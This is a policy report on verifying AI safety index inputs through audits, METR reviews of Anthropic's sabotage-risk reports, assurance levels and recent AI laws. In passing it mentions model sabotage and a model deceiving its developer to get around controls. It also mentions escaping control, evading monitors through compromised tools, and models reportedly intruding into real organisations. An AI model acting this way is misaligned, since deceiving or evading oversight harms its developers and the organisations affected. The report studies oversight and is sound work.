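The trial shows that an audit can be badly wrong when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, even if dishonest auditors can lose their certificates under the rules. It compared two kinds of audit, so it doesn't measure how much an audit improves on a company's own figures.

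### Which features carry over to AI?

The common fund would be the easiest to copy. AI companies, foundations or governments could pay into it, and its managers could set the fee before anyone knew the result. The Gujarat prices also suggest that a low price can be a warning sign. If an audit costs much less than the work it is supposed to involve, the auditor probably didn't do that work.

Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in the trial, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Only a small number of organisations can test whether an advanced model might help someone make a biological weapon, and some of them already work for the developers. If five were qualified and two had ties to the company, only three would be left to choose from. A new auditor also needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this is expensive, it may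 be better to assign auditors for longer than a year.

Repeat checks work best when a second team can measure the same thing. The colleges sampled the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, and a second AI auditor could similarly repeat a test on a stored copy of a model. But two auditors could disagree about whether a company monitors its AI systems adequately without either making a factual mistake. An accuracy bonus for such judgments would reward the first auditor for guessing what the second would say.

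Gujarat's fall in pollution is less likely to carry over to AI indices than its improvement in reporting, because the state's regulator could shut a plant down, while the publisher of an AI index can only lower a grade.

### Outside reviews of developers' risk reports

METR, a nonprofit, has done the closest thing to an audit of an AI developer's safety claims. In 2025, it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of sabotage, where a model deliberately undermines the people using it. METR (2025) saw both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report and obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. METR also told readers that the redactions were justified on balance, which readers could not have judged for themselves.

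The following March, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

A third review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about models automating research and development. The reviewers also drew on evidence from their work on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions about it. They tried to mark every conclusion that depended on non-public evidence. METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines discussed in the review, so the process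 probably improved the report as well as checking it.

In all three cases, Anthropic wrote the argument and METR assessed it. Reviewers in that position can find a weak step in the reasoning but may never learn about a risk the company left out.

METR had more freedom in a project covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It tested internal models, read their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and examined non-public evidence on how the companies control their AI agents. The project was about the risk of losing control of AI systems, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but, according to METR (2026), had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March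 2026)* (2026) says the arrangement gave METR more direct access and more independence than earlier outside evaluations had.

METR relies on donations and has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free model access and computing credits. This avoids much of the conflict of interest in Gujarat. But a nonprofit still needs a company's permission to inspect it, and a company that disliked one review could refuse the next.

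Reviews also remain largely optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board, can demand an outside review of its risk reports. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 edition and urged it to ask for one next time. That edition left out the details of one incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's model Claude had read about the incident, rated it important and advised that the company could publish it in some form. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, although here it recommended more disclosure than the company made.

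### Four levels of assurance

Readers need a way to tell a three-week review from a three-year inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers. At higher levels, auditors get more access and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
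|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment; differences between written policy and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Samples of test logs, records of decisions, and interviews across departments | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any part of the company | Deception using compromised monitoring tools or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
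| AAL-4 | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. It lists METR's 2025 review among the first AAL-1 audits, but notes that work at this level would not meet some other industries' standards for an audit.

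Brundage and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about payment as the Gujarat researchers. A fee that doesn't depend on the findings is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. They want progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, and they would bar the audited company from paying the auditor at AAL-3. In other fields, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees may threaten its independence. They doubt that AI auditors could always stay below those shares, because there are so few advanced developers to audit.

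Some of the paper's nearly 50 authors work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI companies, and would probably benefit if audits became common. This is a reason to treat its cost estimates and optimism with some caution. The authors describe the costs as very uncertain.

### Do the inputs affect the grades?

The case for auditing index inputs holds only if inputs affect grades, grades affect decisions, errors are likely, and auditors can find them at an acceptable cost.

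In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, a single exaggerated claim could change the published results of some companies but not most. Suppose an audit exposed such a claim and every reviewer took 0.3 points off the company's grade in one domain. Its overall score would fall by 0.05. That would lower Google DeepMind from a C to a C- and Meta from a D+ to a D, and it would put Z.ai behind Alibaba Cloud. The same cut would not change the grade or rank of any of the other six companies. An auditor looking for single exaggerations that changed a published result could therefore concentrate on Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

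Defenders of wider audits can reply that exaggerations add up. Anthropic's score of 2.66 looks safe against one correction of 0.05, but eight such corrections would lower it to 2.26, a C. Reviewers also choose their own weights, so the publisher can't be sure which claim will influence them.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only disclosure, so an auditor could prove a figure wrong without changing the score. Auditing the figures would mainly protect people who reuse them.

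### Do the grades affect decisions?

The weakest premise is probably that index grades change companies' behaviour. A poor grade does a company little harm, and the evidence that rankings change behaviour comes mostly from *Doing Business*, which had far more influence than any AI index has now. Gujarat's results are also discouraging, since more accurate reports led to cleaner plants mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

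However, an index's influence can grow, and it can be indirect. The transparency index team says its first edition contributed to European law. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when buying AI systems, and expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. If a government began using index grades in the same way, a false input could help a company win a contract.

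For now, an index's influence alone can hardly justify an audit that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The cost is easier to justify if regulators, insurers and customers can also use the findings.

### Are errors likely?

Nobody has publicly proved that a company gave an AI index falsified data, and some evidence favours the developers. Epoch AI's scores on a science test closely matched the developers' own, and METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. A sceptic could fairly question whether independent audits are worth paying for when the problem may not exist.

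One reply is that misreporting is hard to count until someone takes a second measurement. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, but only the colleges' readings showed how unreliable they were. The companies that gave METR access had also volunteered, and companies with something to hide are less likely to volunteer.

The 29% figure from Gujarat is still a poor guide to AI. A plant could lose its electricity over a bad reading, which gave it a much stronger reason to want a false reading than a developer has to exaggerate in a survey. A weaker motive doesn't prevent honest mistakes, though. Anthropic, for example, did not know that its test environment was connected to the internet.

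A small pilot audit would provide better evidence than either analogy. If 5% of an index's inputs were false, a random sample of 60 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no false ones (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Finding none would be fairly strong evidence that fewer than 5% of the inputs were false, provided the checkers could recognise a false one. At two hours per input, checking the sample would take one person about three weeks. Claims about internal practices would take much longer to check, because the checkers would first need to see the company's records.

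### Can auditors find errors at an acceptable cost?

Auditing all nine companies in the AI Safety Index at AAL-1 would cost between $2.7 million and $5.4 million per edition, or twice that each year. AAL-2 would cost at least $9 million per edition. An AAL-1 audit also covers only one AI system, so it would leave most claims about whistleblowing or company governance unchecked.

An audit that takes the company's statements largely at face value would miss deliberate concealment, and it might also make readers too confident. The energy company Enron and the payments firm Wirecard both had auditors before their frauds came to light. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes that an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less.

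An audit's findings can also be accurate but too narrow or out of date. For example, an audit might find that a public chatbot is well protected while the company's own engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Or the company might loosen a safety filter a week after the auditors leave. The paper proposes publishing each audit's scope and assurance level, and withdrawing its conclusions when the system changes significantly. This would help careful readers, but news reports that reduce 37 indicators to a letter grade would probably say that a company was audited without mentioning that the audit was AAL-1.

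A third drawback of requiring audits is that some companies may decline to participate. Suppose five companies each answer 34 survey questions, 5% of the answers are false, and one company drops out because the publisher requires an audit. The auditors correct about seven false answers from the other four companies. The departing company's answers are lost, including about two false ones and 32 true ones. The audit requirement is worthwhile only if a false answer does nearly four times as much harm as a missing one.

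Companies may be more willing than this example assumes, since four of them accepted METR's terms. Those terms let them control the disclosure of their secrets, which suggests that confidentiality matters to them at least as much as possible criticism. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. An index could do the same by giving no credit for claims that a company won't let anyone check, although companies that already skip the survey would have nothing to lose by refusing.

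### Cheaper alternatives

The simplest of several alternatives to a full audit is to use only public evidence, as the National Cyber Security Index does. This requires no confidential access, but much public evidence is still self-reported, and companies get no credit for good practices that they have sound reasons to keep secret. The AI Safety Index would also have to drop its survey, which has revealed information that companies had not published elsewhere.

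Labels would let an index keep unverified information while warning readers about it. A publisher could mark each input as "confirmed by an outsider", "document seen" or "company's word only". The Future of Life Institute already names its sources in the appendices, so it would mainly have to sort them and put the labels next to the grades. Labelling its 333 entries would take about 28 hours at five minutes each. A company with many inputs marked "company's word only" would have a reason to send documents. But some readers might take that label to mean that a claim is false.

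Score ranges would show whether doubts about a company's claims affect its grade. Reviewers would grade each company twice, once accepting its unverified claims and once ignoring them. If ignoring those claims took 0.3 points off Google DeepMind's governance grade and changed nothing else, the institute would publish a range of 1.96 to 2.01, or C- to C. Readers would see that the letter grade depended on unverified claims. But the range would reflect only the doubts reviewers knew about, so it would miss any errors in documents that seemed reliable.

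Auditing a random sample is the only one of these options that lets auditors estimate how common false inputs are, though it will usually miss any particular false input.

The publisher could audit only material inputs, which are those whose correction could change a grade or rank. It would then need provisional grades before the audit, which would lengthen the timetable. Companies far from a cut-off could also guess that nobody would check them, unless the publisher added a small random sample of the remaining inputs.

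### Three inputs compared

The best option depends on the claim, which might be a company's published whistleblowing policy, its survey answer saying that it monitors everything its internal AI agents do, or a report that its model failed a test of dangerous biological knowledge.

| Option | Published whistleblowing policy | Claim about internal monitoring | Dangerous-capability result |
|---|---|---|---|
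| Public evidence only | Enough to confirm the text | No credit, even if the claim is true | Readers see the score but usually can't repeat the test |
| Label | Document seen | Company's word only | Company's word only, unless an outsider has repeated the test |
| Score range | Unnecessary for the text | Useful: one grade with credit for the claim and one without | Less useful, because the true result could be far from the reported one |
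| Audit of a random sample | Quick, but unlikely to find much | Valuable if selected, but needs logs and interviews | Valuable if selected, but needs the model without its safeguards |
| Audit of material inputs | Rarely needed | Needed if the company is near a cut-off | May be skipped if the grade is safe, even though the result matters for public safety |

The policy doesn't need an audit if the index scores only its text. A claim that the policy protects employees would need one, because the text doesn't show how the company handled real complaints.

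The monitoring claim is harder to verify because almost all the evidence is inside the company. Internal monitoring is one of four indicators for existential safety in the AI Safety Index, so with equal weights it counts for 1/24 of the overall score. A false claim that raised this indicator from an F to a B would add 3.0/24, or 0.125 points, to the overall score, more than twice the effect of the 0.3-point correction discussed earlier.

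An auditor could compare the claim with the monitoring system's logs and ask staff what happens after an alert. A sample of logs would probably expose a system that covered only half of the agents, but it might not expose one that missed a single secret project. Until someone has checked, the most honest treatment is to label the claim and give a score range. For the four companies in METR's project, the index could also use any information about their controls in the project's public report.

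The biology result most needs an audit because the company may have relied on the test when it decided to release the model. A mistake could therefore put people at risk, even if the company would have received a C either way. An AAL-1 auditor could switch off the safety filters and run its own biology questions. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests and could find out whether it had published only the favourable results.

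An index publisher doesn't have to pay for independent audits. The AI Safety Index already uses safety benchmarks that Stanford runs, and it could use an auditor's findings in the same way and print the assurance level beside them.

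## What do recent laws and agreements require to be checked?

An index could use an auditor's findings at no cost if the law made developers commission and publish them. Illinois will require this of the largest developers from 2028. Other recent laws mostly oblige developers to publish documents and report serious incidents, and they penalise some false statements. This is the position in early October 2026:

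| Law | Developers covered | Main disclosures | Who checks | Maximum penalty for a false statement | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Those using over 10²⁶ operations to train a model; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, model reports, incidents | State officials; no audit | $1 million | Framework and model reports |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | Much the same | State officials; no audit | $1 million, then $3 million | The same, plus a list of large developers |
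| Illinois SB 315, main duties from 2028 | The same | Much the same | A yearly independent auditor, and state officials | $1 million, then $3 million | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; fuller duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation, risk assessments, incidents | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission | A summary of the training data, and sometimes of safety documents |

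The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar, apart from the audits in Illinois.

### Could a false survey answer be illegal?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessments and the security of unreleased model weights. When the developer releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes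 control.

The ban on false statements also applies outside these documents. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large developer also may not make one about whether it follows its framework. The ban has no exception for interviews or questionnaires, so it presumably applies to some answers in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Anthropic's answer that its framework is substantially implemented seems to be on a subject the ban covers. Google DeepMind's answer about protecting employees who go to the media probably isn't, because its link to catastrophic risk is much weaker. A court could read the ban more narrowly.

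Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. If Anthropic had denied in May that its models had attacked real organisations, the exemption would have depended on whether its mistaken belief was reasonable, given that it already held records of the attacks.

SB 53 sets a fine only for large developers, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. In the earlier example of a lie worth $200,000, deterring the developer took a 4% chance of exposure. Adding a $1 million fine to its losses would lower that to about 3.3%. The fine helps a little, but the bigger problem is that the law doesn't make anyone responsible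 for checking what developers report.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The law limits this by requiring large developers to publish a minimum amount of information. Surveys are voluntary, though, so a cautious lawyer could still advise a company not to answer one.

Index publishers can't use these laws to sue over a false answer. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, and in California only the attorney general can seek fines, although covered employees there can sue over retaliation.

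### How thresholds decide which figures exist

The states count all the computing power that goes into a model, including later fine-tuning. AI21 Labs' figure of 6 × 10²³ operations is 0.6% of the states' threshold, so a developer whose largest model was that size would have no obligations under their laws. The European Union would treat such a model as general-purpose, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at about 10²³ operations. Its provider would have to document the model's computing power and energy use, but would give those figures to regulators only on request, so the people compiling an index might never see them.

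Disclosure requirements depend on a developer's revenue as well as the computing power it uses. Suppose two developers each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and one had revenue of $490 million last year while the other had $510 million. The smaller company has to publish little more than contact details, a release date, the languages and types of output, and the intended uses and restrictions. The larger one must also publish its safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. An index comparing them would have far more evidence about the larger company, even if both had tested their models equally well.

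New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by computing power. An amendment replaced this with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

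Outsiders often can't tell whether a company is above the computing threshold. SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to favour ones that people outside the company can verify.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) requires each large developer to file a statement of its names, addresses, contacts and main owners, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day it leaves false information uncorrected. New York will publish a list of the companies that file. Index makers could check whether a company they grade is on it, although a missing company might be below the thresholds for large developers or might have failed to file.

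### What counts as an incident?

New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same four kinds of "critical safety incident" as California and Illinois:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured.
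- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A company would therefore not have to report the theft of its most dangerous model under the first definition unless someone got hurt. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that amendments to SB 53 had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm.

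SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report that its models broke into three real organisations in 2026. Nothing in the company's account suggests an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and the intrusions don't clearly fit the fourth category, since their main target was not Anthropic's own controls. If SB 53 had required a report, the deadline would have been 8 August, 15 days after Anthropic discovered the intrusions on 24 July. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which would have made the deadline 27 July.

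Even reported incidents may be of little use to an index, because all three states exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The Future of Life Institute uses incident reporting to governments as an indicator, but if California announced four incidents, the institute's staff would not know which companies had reported them, or whether a company with no reports had been careful or had illegally failed to report.

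Developers normally send the states summaries of the risks from using models internally every three months, and the states keep these confidential too. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made such assessments public, which would have given index makers evidence on a subject for which they now rely heavily on survey answers.

### What will auditors in Illinois examine?

Large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The engrossed bill, which predates the governor's signing of the Act in July 2026, sets out the details.

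The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law that covers the safety framework, model reports, summaries of internal risks, and false statements. On a literal reading, an auditor could compare a developer's survey answers about its framework with the evidence inside the company. The audit does not cover the sections on incident reporting and whistleblowing.

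The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking or copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could make it harder for an auditor to compare thousands of test records.

Under the bill, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. Auditors must also disclose their conflicts of interest and have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of advanced models. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the bill has none of the safeguards from the Gujarat trial.

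The lead auditor signs a report that describes any significant departures from the law, assesses the developer's internal controls and explains the audit's methods. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets or details that would threaten security, but it must describe and justify these redactions as far as it safely can. A developer that fails to hire an auditor faces the same maximum fines as one that makes a false statement.

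Index makers could use the published report straight away, for instance to mark a framework as externally checked. A smaller provision would also help them. It requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, partly so that others can verify claims about a model. But a finding of substantial compliance shows only that a company followed its own framework, and a weak framework is easier to follow than a strict one.

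The bill also lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead, if Illinois approves it. The standard must include audits of both catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting, whereas the state's own audits leave out incident reports.

California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require an anonymous whistleblowing process with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois as going further than California by requiring the anonymous process and monthly updates. Neither law requires companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Both protect employees who report to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but these provisions do not mention the press, so a company could comply fully and still score 0 on the institute's question about going to the media.

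### California will regulate auditors before it requires audits

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider auditors' expertise and their independence from the companies they assess, and develop procedures for suspending or removing them. Auditors can charge market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

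The law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, and the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote it, calls the framework voluntary. One incentive for an audit is that a developer sued over harm from its model can cite it, although the audit doesn't settle the case. Auditing organisations must report their standards, their methods and any changes in their public or private funding that bear on their independence. They don't have to publish what they found at each developer, so an index maker would learn more from these reports about the auditors than about the developers.

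The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not audit a company with which they have a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer a case to the attorney general. The auditor must give its signed report to the company it audited, so readers may know who did an audit but not see the result.

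The register could help index makers judge whether a developer's outside evaluator is independent, but it will open a year after the first Illinois audits begin.

### The European Commission can test models itself

The European Union's AI Act (2024) gives the Commission much stronger powers than any of the three states has. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, access their models to evaluate them, and appoint independent experts to help. It can also fine a provider that gives it incorrect or misleading information. For a company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be 3% of that revenue, or $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The fine applies to information the Commission has requested, so a false answer to an index's questionnaire would not normally trigger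 it.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and its provider has to assess and reduce that risk. The state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would need a systemic-risk assessment in Europe but no transparency report in those states.

The Act doesn't require every such provider to hire an outside evaluator. Providers can choose to sign the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply, and those that sign agree to independent external evaluations of models with systemic risk. They can skip these evaluations if the new model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed, or if they searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception may matter because few organisations can test for biological or cyber dangers.

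Under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach that includes the theft of model weights can also require a report within five days, even if nobody was hurt. This report goes to the authorities, not the public. Signatories also send the Commission detailed reports on their models, but they have to publish summaries only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for participation in the Code. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. An index can easily confirm that a company signed, but a signature shows only what the company has promised.

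### Voluntary arrangements

Under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, companies answer a public questionnaire about how they identify risks, test their models and govern their work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers. The institute counts participation as an indicator, but the process includes no independent audit and no penalty for a false answer. The answers are still self-reported, though index makers can compare them with a company's other statements.

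On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the agreement. The companies were the chipmaker Nvidia and five of the nine in the AI Safety Index: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It would help index makers only if the auditors published what they had examined and who had chosen them.

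Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match it. Evaluators with continuing access could see tests that a company never published and notice when a safeguard changed after an audit. As with METR's reviews, though, their value to readers would depend on whether they could publish criticism without the company's approval. The pledges are less than a month old and don't appear to have led to any published findings yet.

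### Which index inputs do these checks reach?

| Kind of input | Legal or voluntary check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | State bans cover some false answers about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks; an Illinois auditor could examine these | Nobody has to verify the survey as a whole |
| Company documents | Illinois auditors will examine compliance with safety frameworks; the European Commission can demand supporting documents | Many other policies, including most details of whistleblowing policies |
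| Tests run by the company | Illinois auditors can examine the records behind a risk report; the Commission can run its own evaluation | Individual scores, unless an auditor or the Commission chooses to repeat the test |
| Tests run by others | The EU Code requires some external evaluations; California will register certain auditors | Most public benchmarks, and many financial ties between developers and evaluators |
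| Figures supplied by governments | None of these instruments | All such figures, including answers to the Global Cybersecurity Index |

The law therefore provides some protection against lies in survey answers but doesn't require anyone to check them. The gap is widest for the institute's questions about how a company handles whistleblowers and what ties it has to its outside testers. For example, SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but not whether its investment fund owns shares in any of those evaluators.

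These checks also leave out several inputs that don't come from the survey. None of these laws or agreements requires anyone to verify what developers pay their data workers, which the Foundation Model Transparency Index has covered. Military use is another gap, because the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and the state laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. An index that grades companies on their military contracts will still have to rely on the companies, the press and whatever the government releases.
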